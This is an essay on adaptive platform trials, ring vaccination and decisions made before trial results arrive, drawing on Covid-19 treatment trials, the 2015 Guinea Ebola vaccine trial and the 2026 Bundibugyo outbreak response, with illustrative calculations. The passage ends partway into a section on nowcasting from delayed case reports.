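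The steering committee had not seen the results of the dexamethasone comparison when it calculated that 2,000 patients on the drug and 4,000 on usual care would probably be enough to detect a fall in deaths from 20% to 16%. It closed the dexamethasone group on 8 June because enrolment had passed 2,000. The estimated effect therefore doesn't have the upward bias of a trial that stops when the results look good. The comparison was fast because the trial took little time to prepare and enrolled about 140 patients a day across the whole trial.

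The dexamethasone finding was also more likely to last than the findings for the antibody drugs. Dexamethasone reduces the patient's own inflammation, so a mutation in the spike protein doesn't directly disable it.

### Sending more patients to the better treatment

REMAP-CAP is a platform trial for severe pneumonia that uses more adaptive features than RECOVERY. Researchers planned it after the 2009 flu pandemic and began recruiting in 2016, so it was already running when Covid-19 arrived. *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care* reports that the trial has enrolled more than 13,000 patients in over 300 hospitals. The investigators group treatments into domains and can randomise the same patient in several of them, as they have done with nearly half of those enrolled.

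At each planned analysis, investigators update a Bayesian model and compare the probabilities that a treatment is superior, equivalent or useless with thresholds fixed in advance. They can also use response-adaptive randomisation, which assigns a larger share of new patients to treatments that are doing well.

One comparison covered two drugs that block interleukin-6, a signal that drives inflammation. According to *Host-Based Treatments for Severe COVID-19*, 353 intensive-care patients received tocilizumab, 48 received sarilumab and 402 received neither. *Tocilizumab and COVID-19* reports that both drugs gave patients more days without organ support in the first 21 and improved survival at 90 days.

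The investigators later compared tocilizumab and sarilumab directly. At a planned analysis, the probability that the two drugs were equivalent exceeded 90%, the threshold for declaring equivalence. *Tocilizumab, sarilumab and anakinra in critically ill patients with COVID-19* reports that the probability fell below 90% once the remaining results arrived, because sarilumab now looked more likely to be the better drug. The investigators still advised treating the two as equally effective, which was sensible when both were in short supply.

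Changing the share of patients assigned to each treatment during a trial is risky when the patients or the virus change too. Suppose a drug that does nothing has a small lead by luck after the first 1,000 patients, so the investigators give it to 80% of the next 1,000. Meanwhile a milder variant takes over, and the risk of death halves for everyone.

| | Deaths on the drug | Deaths on usual care |
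|---|---|---|
| First period, older variant | 145 of 500 (29%) | 155 of 500 (31%) |
| Second period, milder variant | 120 of 800 (15%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Both periods together | 265 of 1,300 (20.4%) | 185 of 700 (26.4%) |

In the totals, the useless drug seems to prevent almost a quarter of deaths, with a p-value of about 0.003, because the drug group contains more patients from the milder period. If the investigators compare the groups within each period and then combine the two differences, the gap is 1.2 points, well within what chance could produce.

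Analysts should compare each patient with concurrent controls, the patients who joined during the same period and could have received either treatment. Using all the controls so far distorts the result more for a drug that joins a platform late. If another useless drug had joined in the second period, 15% of its patients would have died, compared with 26.4% of all the controls so far, so the drug would have looked effective.

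Shifting the allocation also slows the trial. With an 80:20 split, 1,000 patients provide as much information as 640 would with equal groups, so the investigators need 56% more patients for the same precision. If the drug cut the risk of death by 5 percentage points, giving it to 300 extra patients in the second period would save about 15 lives. Equal allocation is usually better in a large epidemic, because most patients are outside the trial and a later answer could easily lead to more than 15 extra deaths among them.

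### The 2015 Ebola vaccine trial in Guinea

By the time Ebola vaccine trials were ready in West Africa, the epidemic was already waning. An ordinary trial would have enrolled thousands of people who were unlikely to be exposed to the virus. Researchers in Guinea instead tested a vaccine against the Zaire species of Ebola in the places where the virus was still spreading.

Each time a laboratory confirmed a new case, the team listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts. This group, called a ring, typically had about 80 members. The team randomly assigned each ring to vaccination either immediately or 21 days later. The design paper, *The ring vaccination trial*, says that a placebo was unacceptable because it would have left people at risk unprotected while a vaccine was available. Delaying vaccination instead let the researchers compare the two kinds of ring during the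 wait and still offer the vaccine to everyone eligible.

The analysis included only cases whose symptoms began at least ten days after randomisation, because earlier ones probably came from infections that the vaccine was too late to stop. Among eligible people, there were 20 of these earlier cases in the rings assigned to immediate vaccination and 21 in those assigned to delayed vaccination, as expected if the groups were alike.

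In *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease*, Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues (2017) found no cases from day ten onward among the 2,119 people vaccinated immediately, and 16 among the 3,096 eligible people in the delayed rings. They estimated the vaccine's efficacy at 100%, with an interval of 69% to 100%.

Those 16 cases came from only seven rings, and people in the same ring tend to infect one another, so the researchers compared rings instead of individuals. All seven were among the 47 rings assigned to delayed vaccination, and none were among the 51 assigned to immediate vaccination. If the vaccine did nothing, the probability of this would be 0.0045.

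On 31 July 2015, the independent board monitoring the trial recommended ending randomisation, although the interim result had not met the early-stopping boundary of 0.0027. Cases were falling, and the board doubted that the team could find many more rings. The decision was reasonable by the standard Chick and colleagues use, because continuing would have left half of any new rings unprotected for three weeks and produced very little information.

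The immediate group included only people who accepted the vaccine, while the delayed group included everyone eligible. This weakens the comparison, because people who accept a vaccine may differ in their risk. When the researchers limited the delayed group to people who had consented on the first day, ten cases in four rings remained. The estimated efficacy was still 100%, with a lower limit of 63.5%.

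Starting late was a bigger problem. The team formed no ring around 281 of the 476 confirmed cases in Guinea during the trial, mostly in March and April 2015, when it was still piloting the trial and training staff. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* notes that ring trials can pause between outbreaks. A team that already has a protocol, approvals and trained staff could form rings around the early cases in the next outbreak.

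### Faster but weaker outcome measures

Investigators can also save time by measuring an outcome that happens sooner. In the earlier vaccine example, a test that is right 70% of the time and reports in one week is worth slightly more (22.5) than one that is right 80% of the time but takes two weeks (22).

The RECOVERY trial shows what a faster measure can miss. *Dexamethasone in Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19* gives the number of deaths at several dates, so one can calculate what the trial would have found with shorter follow-up. The figures below are the difference in the percentage of patients who died, so a negative number favours dexamethasone.

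| Patients' condition at the start | By day 7 | By day 14 | By day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | −5.8 | −6.1 | −12.1 |
| On oxygen only | −4.4 | −3.5 | −2.9 |
| Neither | 0.0 | +1.7 | +3.7 |

A seven-day measure would have led to the right choice for patients on ventilators or oxygen, though it would have understated the benefit for those on ventilators and overstated it for those on oxygen. It would have shown no sign of harm in patients who needed neither. A health service could then have given the drug to everyone, reasoning that it helped the sickest and did not harm the rest.

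The faster measure would also have saved little time. Recruitment took 81 days, and the investigators announced their results eight days after it closed, without waiting for every patient to reach day 28.

REMAP-CAP counted each patient's days without organ support, which gives more information than whether the patient died and is available by day 21. For the interleukin-6 drugs, the effect on this outcome was in the same direction as the effect on survival at 90 days. That supports using days without organ support for similar drugs, but a drug that gets patients off ventilators sooner might still harm them later.

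For vaccines, the quick measure is usually the immune response. In another trial of the Ebola vaccine, 94% of 500 recipients had antibodies after a month, but nobody knew what level of antibodies protects a person. The Guinea team chose not to take blood samples, because the trial was already hard enough to run, so it could not investigate this. The samples might not have settled the question anyway, because there were no cases among vaccinated people after day ten. Measuring the immune response alongside cases of disease takes extra work, but it can make the immune response usable as a quick measure in the next outbreak.

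### Criticisms and replies

Regulators worry that investigators could use the flexibility of adaptive trials to get the answer they want. In June 2025 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, endorsed a draft guideline, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*. It acknowledges that these designs could speed up drug development without lowering standards.

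*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies objected to having to justify an adaptive design more thoroughly than a fixed one. They have a point, because a fixed trial that reports too late is also a poor choice, yet investigators don't have to justify choosing one. But an adaptive trial can go wrong in ways that its final report doesn't show, so it is reasonable to ask investigators to simulate the design beforehand and publish its error rates.

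Bayesian thresholds are also disputed. A rule such as "stop when the probability of benefit exceeds 99%" doesn't by itself limit how often useless drugs pass. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* cites 1994 work by Lewis and Berry showing that designers can adjust the penalties for wrong decisions in such a rule until its false-positive rate is acceptable.

News of interim results can also change who takes part. In Guinea, 66% of eligible people in the immediate rings accepted the vaccine, compared with 84% in the rings vaccinated after randomisation ended. Henao-Restrepo and colleagues attribute the rise partly to public knowledge of the interim results and partly to the inclusion of children. The news did no harm there because randomisation was over, but in a trial that is still randomising it could leave the control group empty or unrepresentative. Investigators therefore usually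 keep interim results within a separate committee.

The most active recent debate is about whether to use older controls. Using only concurrent controls is safe, but it discards data from many patients. Some statisticians prefer to keep the older controls and adjust them for the change in risk over time, which they estimate from the treatments present in both periods. This assumes that the change affected every group alike. Omicron made some antibody drugs ineffective but not others, so a model that relied on one of the ineffective drugs would have estimated the change incorrectly.

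Interim analyses make it harder to correct for changes over time. Krotka, Posch and Bofill Roig (2025), in *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, simulated a platform in which a second treatment joins late and the first has an interim analysis. Because the first treatment's results affect when it leaves, the patients used to estimate the change over time are no longer a neutral sample. This can bias the estimate for the second treatment and raise its false-positive rate. In the simulations, their new estimator substantially reduced both problems and had more power than an analysis of concurrent controls alone, but the researchers chose how the risk changed.

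*Estimands and estimation in trials with time trends* (2026) points out that even an analysis restricted to concurrent controls may need to adjust for period, depending on the allocation ratios. The useless drug in the table above is an example, since both of its control groups were concurrent and only the ratio changed. For an urgent decision, the best default is to use concurrent controls, compare within periods, and report any analysis with older controls as a supplement.

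### Signs that a trial has gone wrong

If the death rate among controls changed greatly during a trial, the published report should give results for each period. If it gives only totals and the allocation ratio also changed, the totals may be as misleading as those for the useless drug.

An unusually large benefit from a trial that stopped early is probably an overestimate. The trial's report should say how many patients' outcomes were still unknown when it stopped, and whether the finding held up once those outcomes were known, as it did for dexamethasone.

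Changes made to an analysis after the data come in deserve suspicion, but they can be legitimate. RECOVERY's investigators added an adjustment for age when they noticed that the dexamethasone patients were 1.1 years older on average. They also published the results without the adjustment, which were similar. Readers can't make this comparison if a report leaves out the original analysis.

The groups can also become too alike if many controls get the treatment. In RECOVERY, 95% of the dexamethasone group and 8% of the usual care group received a steroid, so the comparison was still informative. If half of the controls had taken one, the measured difference would have been about half as large, and the trial might have missed a real benefit. METR's second study of coding tools failed in another way, because developers refused to work without AI.

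The clearest warning during a trial is a forecast that recruitment will finish after the decision is due. Investigators can add hospitals, simplify the forms or drop a treatment to speed up recruitment. If that isn't enough, they should stop and publish what they have, as the Italian antibody team did.

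## Acting on prior knowledge before any trial has reported

Even RECOVERY, a fast trial, took 98 days to get from a draft protocol to its dexamethasone result, and doctors had to treat patients throughout. Anyone who makes a treatment decision during such a wait is acting on prior beliefs. This includes people who refuse to use an untested treatment, because refusing makes sense only if the treatment seems unlikely enough to work or likely enough to do harm.

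### Turning existing knowledge into a probability

The best starting estimate of whether something will work is the success rate of similar attempts. By March 2022, the RECOVERY trial had found four treatments that reduced deaths in at least some patients with Covid-19, and six that did not. Specialists had chosen all ten as promising, so about 40% is a reasonable starting estimate for a new treatment that has passed similar screening, and the estimate should be lower for one that has not.

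Laboratory and animal results should then change the starting figure by an amount that depends on how much more often they occur with treatments that work than with treatments that don't. Suppose nine in ten effective antiviral drugs stop a virus in a laboratory dish, but six in ten useless ones do too. Success in the dish then multiplies the odds that a drug works by 1.5 (nine divided by six), which raises a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) to 27%. Multiplying again for a second dish experiment would be a mistake if it could give a false positive for the same reason as the first.

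Experts can supply figures that no dataset contains. They should each write down a number before the group discusses it, because the first or most senior speaker tends to sway the others. Publishing the numbers lets other people challenge them. CDC's *Model parameters and assumptions for branching process model of Ebola disease outbreak* lists its priors for the 2026 outbreak. The prior for the average number of people each patient infects, before subtracting the transmission that recovery prevents, has a median of 2.87 and a 50% interval of 2.60 to 3.16. Anyone who thinks that range is too narrow can rerun the model with a wider one.

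The last step is to test how much the decision depends on the prior. A decision maker can work out the probability at which the choice would change and check whether any reasonable estimate lies on the other side of it, rather than argue over whether a chance is 25% or 35%.

### Two Covid-19 decisions

On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for hospital patients with Covid-19 who could not join a trial. The drug had stopped the coronavirus in monkey kidney cells. In a small French study, the virus cleared faster in 20 patients who took it than in 16 who did not. But the researchers had left out six other treated patients, including one who died and three who went into intensive care. Chloroquine, a close relative of the drug, had also stopped influenza and dengue viruses in lab dishes, but then failed in people.

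RECOVERY's results on hydroxychloroquine were clear by early June. In the final results, 27.0% of the 1,561 patients given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 on usual care. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June. By then, demand for the drug had caused shortages for people with lupus, who depend on it.

Britain took a different kind of gamble on 30 December 2020, when its government decided to give second vaccine doses up to 12 weeks after the first, instead of the three weeks used in Pfizer's trial, so that more people could get a first dose while vaccine was scarce. One dose each for two people prevents more illness than two doses for one person if a single dose gives more than half the protection of two. Two doses had prevented 95% of cases, so a single dose had to prevent more than 47.5% for the delay to be the better choice.

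The government's advisers calculated from the trial data that a single dose was 89% effective in the third week after it was given. Pfizer correctly objected that no data showed protection lasting beyond three weeks. But the policy would have failed only if protection had averaged less than 47.5% over the next nine weeks, and such a rapid decline would have been unusual. The government could also change course quickly if it was wrong.

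In May 2021, when the Delta variant was spreading, the UK cut the gap between doses to eight weeks for older and more vulnerable people. About a week later, Public Health England estimated that one dose prevented only 33% of symptomatic Delta cases, compared with 88% for two doses of the Pfizer vaccine. By that measure, giving two people one dose each would now prevent fewer cases than giving one person both, the reverse of the original calculation, although a single dose still worked much better against hospital admission.

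The British advisers had data from a large randomised trial with one important gap, and their best estimate would have had to change a lot to alter their choice. The FDA had much weaker evidence, and the record of similar drugs suggested the opposite.

### A vaccine for a related virus

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda declared an outbreak of Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Zaire species that had caused most earlier epidemics. There was no proven vaccine or treatment for it. Health agencies did have a large stockpile of Ervebo, the vaccine that had worked against the Zaire species in the Guinea ring trial, and had to decide whether to use it.

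The two viruses are not close relatives. In a briefing for national vaccine advisers on 10 June, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2026) said that they share only about 60–65% of their protein sequence, much like measles and the cattle disease rinderpest. By comparison, Omicron's spike protein is about 97% the same as the original coronavirus's, yet the difference was enough to defeat most antibody drugs. This suggests a low prior probability of protection but doesn't rule it out. Vets have used measles vaccine to protect puppies from canine distemper, which is caused by another virus in the measles group.

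People vaccinated against Ebola have antibodies that partly recognise the new virus, Bundibugyo. *Cross-reactive Bundibugyo antibody responses after licensed Ebola vaccines* (2026) covered 179 West African adults and children who had received one of two Ebola vaccines. Three months after a dose of Ervebo, antibody levels were about eight times lower against Bundibugyo than against Zaire, according to CIDRAP's *Existing vaccines induce antibody response against the Ebola virus*. Filovirus CORC (2026), a consortium of Ebola researchers, put the gap at about tenfold or more across several studies and noted that the antibody level needed for protection is still unknown.

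Other laboratory studies have also found signs that vaccinated people's immune systems recognise Bundibugyo virus. In a study of 1,081 vaccinated people in the DRC, about half of those in Beni, in the east, had antibodies that reacted with the virus, though the pattern in Mbandaka, in the west, was markedly different. DZIF's *Ebola vaccine induces T cell cross-reactivity against Bundibugyo virus in humans* reported in October that the vaccine also primes T cells, another part of the immune system, to react to the virus. All of these studies tested whether the immune system recognises the virus, and none showed whether recognition prevents illness, so together they add less than their number suggests.

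Animal experiments test protection directly. In a 2011 study, three of four macaques survived a lethal dose of Bundibugyo virus after one injection of an early version of the vaccine. WHO cautioned that the monkey studies were very small, gave inconsistent results and did not use the licensed product.

### What the first patients suggested

Evidence from the outbreak itself came in July. *Reconsidering the rVSVΔG-ZEBOV-GP vaccine during the 2026 Bundibugyo virus outbreak* (2026), a comment in The Lancet Infectious Diseases by Kuppalli, Lokudu and colleagues, covered more than 1,000 confirmed cases up to 24 June. Nine of the patients had previously received Ervebo, and all nine survived. At the hospital in Mongbwalu, a mining town near the start of the outbreak, eight health workers probably caught the disease from one patient. The three who had previously been vaccinated survived, and the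 other five died.

If vaccination made no difference, there would be a 1 in 56 chance that the three survivors were exactly the three vaccinated workers. But no laboratory confirmed these infections, and people notice and report clusters like this because they are striking.

The nine survivors are harder to interpret. If 24% of patients were dying, roughly the share suggested by the 242 deaths with a known vaccination status, nine unprotected patients would all survive about 8% of the time. If 48% were dying, as in the official September count, all nine would survive only 0.3% of the time. But the vaccination histories came mainly from interviews with patients, and those who died quickly may never have been interviewed. Kuppalli and colleagues list this among several biases and call the findings "hypothesis-generating signals".

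A rough calculation suggests that the vaccine prevents illness as well as death. Past campaigns in the region vaccinated about 370,000 people, equal to nearly 3% of the population of the two worst-affected provinces, but vaccinated people made up less than 1% of confirmed cases. Taken literally, this means they caught the disease about a third as often as everyone else. The comparison is unreliable because the campaigns concentrated on particular towns and professions, some of the doses went to other provinces and to Uganda, and many patients' records were incomplete. In June, Filovirus CORC had recommended a more rigorous study comparing the vaccination histories of patients with those of similar people who stayed well. It would have been cheap and could have made the prior estimate more precise within weeks.

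One possible prior that Ervebo protects people against this virus is 20%, half the RECOVERY success rate, because Ervebo targets a different virus. Suppose one unvaccinated macaque in three would have survived the dose of virus, compared with four in five after a vaccine that protects macaques. Three survivors out of four are then about four times as likely if the vaccine protects macaques. But some vaccines protect macaques and fail in people. If 80% of vaccines that work in people also work in macaques, and so do 40% of those that fail in people, the result multiplies the odds of human protection by only about 1.6, which raises the probability from 20% to 28%.

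The surviving patients might raise this a little and the inconsistent monkey studies might lower it, so 30% is a reasonable round figure, though someone else could defend 15% or 50%.

### The decisions from May to November

On 28 May, WHO (2026) advised against using Ervebo in the outbreak outside controlled research, saying the evidence was too limited to estimate how well the vaccine would protect anyone. In a June briefing, WHO added that a vaccine that failed could give people a false sense of security, weaken their use of proven precautions, and damage trust in Ebola vaccination. It also wanted to prioritize vaccines made for Bundibugyo virus, because only a few candidates can be tested properly during an outbreak.

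On 20 July, Kuppalli and colleagues argued for offering Ervebo to health workers and other frontline staff while measuring how well it worked, which they thought could fit within WHO's advice. On 31 July, a WHO advisory group reviewed new animal data. The group recommended taking Ervebo straight into a Phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing, because no Bundibugyo vaccine was ready (WHO, 2026). All but one member agreed (Beaney, 2026, *WHO calls for Phase III Ervebo vaccine trial amid Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak*). The group warned that the vaccine might prevent deaths without doing much to prevent illness or transmission.

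Sania Nishtar, head of Gavi, the alliance that funds the vaccine stockpile, went further on 18 August. In *The Ebola situation is grave; we must use every tool*, Nishtar (2026) pointed to 440,000 available doses and urged WHO's immunisation advisers to be bold in setting out how emergency use could run alongside trials. That week, WHO (2026) and Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, announced the release of 20,000 doses for a trial and 50,000 for health and frontline workers.

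The DRC began vaccinating frontline workers on 27 August in the northern province of Tshopo. Xinhua's *DR Congo launches Ebola vaccination under compassionate-use framework* (2026) reports that the government called this compassionate use, meaning access to an unproven product outside a trial, but planned to collect data on the results. In its updated guidance of 31 August, WHO (2026) still found the evidence insufficient and limited the vaccine to research protocols. It also called for a randomised ring trial to produce efficacy data quickly.

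| Date | Event | Nearest count of confirmed cases in the DRC |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | WHO advises research use only | 598 (8 June) |
| 31 July | WHO advisers recommend a Phase 3 trial | 3,895 (early August) |
| 27 August | Vaccination of frontline workers begins | 5,713 (25 August) |
| 31 August | WHO repeats that use should be within research | over 6,000 (1 September) |
| 19 September | Vaccination reaches Ituri, the worst-hit province | 7,541 (mid-September) |
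| 23 or 26 October | First dose in the Tumaini trial | 9,552 (21 October) |
| 30 November | A vaccine made for Bundibugyo virus joins the trial | over 12,100 (30 November) |

The early August count comes from CIDRAP's *Despite quick rollout of trials, Ebola outbreak outpaces response efforts*. The evidence for the vaccine improved modestly between May and August, while confirmed cases rose about tenfold. Much of the change in policy therefore probably reflects the growing harm from delay. Infectious disease specialist Boghuma Titanji had argued in July that decision makers must weigh uncertainty against "the very real cost of waiting".

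### An illustrative calculation

WHO's worry about false reassurance can go into the same sum as the possible benefit. The numbers here are invented, apart from the 30% prior. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the vaccine halves a contact's risk of falling ill. If it does nothing, people who trust it take less care, and their risk rises by a fraction h. Giving the vaccine to everyone then changes the average risk by

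0.7 × h − 0.3 × 0.5.

This is zero when h is 0.15 / 0.7, or about 0.21. If a useless vaccine would raise people's risk by less than 21%, giving it to all contacts is better than withholding it.

The break-even point depends heavily on the prior. It falls to 0.125 if the chance of success is 0.2, and rises to 0.5 if the chance is 0.5. Conversely, if h is 0.1, withholding the vaccine is right only if the chance that it works is below one in six. A health agency that withholds the vaccine without estimating this chance is still acting as if it were low, unless it has other reasons for waiting.

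One such reason is the chance to learn. Suppose a ministry reaches 10,000 contacts during a trial and 40,000 afterwards, and 2% of each group (200 and 800 people) would fall ill without vaccination. The ministry can withhold the vaccine throughout, give it to everyone throughout, or randomly assign the first 10,000 to vaccination either at once or three weeks later, as in Guinea. Under the third option, the delayed dose comes too late to prevent illness from the present exposure, but the ministry learns whether the vaccine works and uses it afterwards only if it does.

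| Extra risk if the vaccine fails (h) | Withhold | Give to all | Randomise, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 150 | 135 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 115 | 132 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 80 | 128 |
| 0.21 | 0 | about 0 | 120 |
| 0.30 | 0 | −60 | 114 |

The figures are expected cases averted. Randomising is much better than withholding in every row, and it beats giving the vaccine to everyone once h is above about 0.024. At the 0.21 break-even point, where giving the vaccine to everyone does no good on average, randomising still averts 120 cases because the ministry can stop using a vaccine that fails.

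The table overstates the trial's value, though. If another 200 cases occur while the ministry prepares the trial, before anyone is vaccinated, randomising is better only when h is above 0.06. If the trial also gives the wrong answer one time in five, the threshold rises to about 0.10. A ministry that thinks false reassurance is a minor problem, and expects a slow and unreliable trial, can reasonably prefer to vaccinate everyone.

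The number of cases after the trial also matters. If the outbreak ends when the trial does, the trial's result has no further use in this outbreak, and randomising beats vaccinating everyone only when h is above 0.21.

### How large could false reassurance be?

The strongest argument for holding back is that a small lapse in precautions can do a lot of harm. Suppose protective clothing and careful routines remove 90% of a health worker's risk. If vaccination leads the worker to skip them in one exposure out of 20, the risk rises from 10% to 14.5% of the unprotected level, a 45% increase. Skipping them in about one exposure out of 42 raises the risk by 21%, the break-even point. If people relax whether or not the vaccine works, the break-even point falls to about 18%.

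WHO's briefing gave no estimate of this effect, and it could be close to zero. Most studies of vaccination against HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancer, found that people did not take more sexual risks afterwards. Ervebo may be different, because many people in eastern Congo know it as a vaccine that works against Ebola, but health workers who have seen colleagues die may not relax their precautions at all. Researchers could check by comparing how often vaccinated and unvaccinated staff use protective equipment, and would have an answer long before any trial could measure illness.

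Withholding the vaccine can also damage trust. WHO said in a briefing that some communities believed the authorities were keeping vaccines from them, and listed anger at the slow response and attacks on burial teams and vehicles. Past campaigns had vaccinated hundreds of thousands of people in the region against a disease with the same name. Officials had to explain why that vaccine was now unsuitable while they needed people to report illness and accept safe burials. If distrust leads families to hide sick relatives, withholding also raises the risk of infection, and the zero in the "withhold" column should be negative.

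The case for early use is strongest for health workers, who face a high risk of infection and on whom the outbreak response depends. Kuppalli and colleagues add that Ervebo was 84–98% effective against the Zaire species during the 2018–20 outbreak in the same region, so vaccination could help in a later outbreak even if it does nothing in the current one. They describe a "no-regret" approach, but also list possible harms, including lost trust and diverted resources.

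The number of lives at stake in the delay can only be roughly estimated. The DRC confirmed about 5,700 cases between early August and 21 October. Nishtar wrote that tracing teams had not identified 70% of new cases as contacts, so a ring campaign might have reached the other 30%. With the 0.3 chance of halving the risk and no false reassurance (h = 0), vaccination would have averted about 250 of the 5,700 cases on average, or about 140 if h was 0.1.

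Both estimates leave out the further infections those patients caused, which could raise the total considerably. They also assume that people get the vaccine in time, although in Guinea its effect appeared only about ten days after vaccination.

### What early use can destroy

A ministry that gives a treatment to everyone may lose the chance to find out whether it works. Contacts who see their neighbours vaccinated immediately are less likely to accept a three-week delay, and health workers may refuse to ask them to wait. Developers of a second vaccine also lose potential participants, because its effect is harder to measure in people who have already had the first.

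By late August 2020, more than 70,000 Americans with Covid-19 had received plasma from recovered patients through a national access programme. Doctors could get the treatment for their patients without enrolling them in a trial. The programme had no randomised control group, so it could not show whether those patients would have done as well without plasma. The RECOVERY trial later randomised more than 11,000 patients, and 24% died whether or not they received plasma.

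Suppose the illustrative ministry offers the vaccine to all contacts while it prepares the trial, a period with 200 expected cases, and that h is 0.1. Early use averts 16 cases on average. With the trial's answer, the ministry would avert 120 of the later cases, 56 more than the 64 it would avert by vaccinating everyone without that answer. Early use is therefore a mistake if it lowers the chance of completing the trial by more than 29 percentage points.

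That is a large drop, but it could happen if contacts come to feel entitled to the vaccine. The ministry can reduce the risk by limiting early use to people who would not be in the trial. The DRC reserved the early doses mainly for frontline workers, while the planned trial was to recruit patients' contacts. It also started early use outside Ituri, in Tshopo and Bas-Uele, which the outbreak had reached more recently. The separation wasn't complete, because the health minister said that patients' contacts would be among the first to receive the vaccine.

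Early use was also slow. By 17 September the campaign had vaccinated 3,771 people, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo expands Ebola vaccination to Ituri, over 3,700 people vaccinated* (2026), although 16,520 doses had arrived. Two days later, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and its partners started BRAVO, a study in Ituri in which they plan to vaccinate about 20,000 frontline workers and follow them for at least six months. It should provide good data on safety and some indication of whether vaccinated workers who fall ill are more likely to survive. Estimating protection is harder without a randomised comparison group, because workers who accept the vaccine may be more careful or work in safer places than those who don't.

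### Tumaini

Tumaini, the randomised vaccine trial, is a platform trial that vaccinates rings of contacts, with Ervebo as its first candidate. Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) is dated 23 October but gives 26 October as the day of the first dose. Either way, the trial started about 12 weeks after the advisers recommended it. RECOVERY took nine days to go from a draft protocol to its first patient, but it was testing a familiar drug in hospitals that were already open, in a country at peace.

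Part of the delay goes back to the spring, when the outbreak began. Researchers already had a trial design for Ebola-type viruses, but they had to adapt it to Bundibugyo virus. They also needed a new sponsor because WHO was no longer taking that role. Filovirus CORC called this a critical issue on 9 June. On 13 October, the trial was still waiting for ethical and regulatory approval, according to *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026) from CEPI, the vaccine-development foundation funding it. Arranging a sponsor and approvals between outbreaks could have removed much of this wait, at a small expense compared with the harm from the cases that accumulated during it.

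The platform design saved time later. WHO's advisers recommended two vaccines made for Bundibugyo virus in early November, and the first, from the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India, entered the trial about four weeks later, on 30 November. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the manufacturer has made about 620,000 doses, so vaccination could begin soon after a good result. Moderna's vaccine was due to enter the trial shortly afterwards.

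Learning whether Ervebo works is less valuable once better-matched vaccines arrive. In May this was one of WHO's reasons for not testing Ervebo first. At the time, the Oxford vaccine seemed about two months from having doses fit for human trials, and it took about six months to reach an efficacy trial. The ministry could have treated the Oxford vaccine's arrival date as uncertain and prepared to test Ervebo while it waited, so that it could test either vaccine.

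WHO announced on 4 November that it expects the vaccine results in early 2027, according to allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances* (2026). Four rings were in place at the time of the announcement, and several more were in preparation. In the Guinea trial, 98 rings were enough because the vaccine seemed to prevent every case. A half-effective vaccine is much harder to detect. Cases appeared in about 15% of Guinea's delayed rings, and a trial would need about 560 rings to have an 80% chance of showing that a vaccine halved that share. A trial could need fewer rings if its analysis counted individual cases or if its rings had more cases than Guinea's did.

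EconoTimes' *Four Participants Vaccinated in DRC Trial Testing Ervebo Against Bundibugyo* (2026) reports that the trial measures severe illness or death instead of infection. This would suit a vaccine that mainly prevents deaths, as the advisers thought Ervebo might, but it would provide less evidence on whether vaccination can slow the outbreak. Because severe illness and death are rarer than infection, the trial would also need more participants unless the vaccine protects better against them than against infection.

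If the first result is inconclusive, the ministry will still have to act on a prior, but a better-informed one. Suppose the trial has an 80% chance of a clear positive result if the vaccine halves the risk, and a 2.5% chance if it does nothing. A result that is not clearly positive would lower the probability that the vaccine works from 0.3 to about 0.08. A smaller trial with a 40% chance of detecting the effect would lower it only to about 0.21. A report of only "no significant benefit" would hide this difference.

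### PARTNERS

Testing treatments went faster. PARTNERS, a WHO-sponsored trial, opened to patients on 2 July, seven weeks after the outbreak was declared. It compares MBP134, a combination of two antibodies, with the antiviral drug remdesivir and with the two drugs together. By early August, three treatment centres had enrolled more than 50 patients, a small share of the roughly 2,900 people whose infections the DRC had confirmed since late June. In early November, WHO said a third drug, maftivimab, would soon be added to the trial.

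A separate trial tests whether obeldesivir, an antiviral pill, prevents illness in people who have had high-risk contact with a patient. According to ANRS, the French agency for research on infectious diseases, each participant has an equal chance of receiving the pill or a placebo, and the trial includes an interim analysis halfway through recruitment. A placebo is easier to justify than it would be for a proven drug, because nobody knows whether the pill works.

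Neither trial had reported results by 4 November, when WHO expected the first treatment findings within months. Doctors have meanwhile had to choose treatments using laboratory evidence and experience with the Zaire species. In the spring of 2020, doctors also had to decide whether to give COVID-19 patients dexamethasone or hydroxychloroquine before trials had reported. Many thought hydroxychloroquine was more promising, but the trials showed that dexamethasone saved lives and hydroxychloroquine did not.

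## Estimating the present from late and incomplete data

A ministry that must act before trial results are available still needs to know how many people are ill today and whether the number is rising. Hospitals and laboratories report cases continually, but the reports arrive late, so the most recent figures are the least complete. A nowcast is an estimate of the present situation made from such data. It doesn't require recruiting patients, so it costs far less than a study, and an agency that keeps dated records can produce one the same day.

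### Counting by two dates

Each record needs the date of the event and the date the report arrived. Suppose a health ministry counts patients by the day their symptoms began, and reports arrive up to three days later. On Friday evening its records look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Symptoms began | Reported the same day | 1 day later | 2 days later | 3 days later | Total so far | Nowcast |
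|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 56 | 94 | 94 | 56 | 300 | 300 |
| Tuesday | 74 | 96 | 98 | 72 | 340 | 340 |
| Wednesday | 70 | 110 | 108 | – | 288 | 360 |
| Thursday | 80 | 120 | – | – | 200 | 400 |
| Friday | 90 | – | – | – | 90 | 450 |

Going by the totals so far, the outbreak has been collapsing since Tuesday. The ministry can correct them by working out how much earlier counts grew as reports came in:

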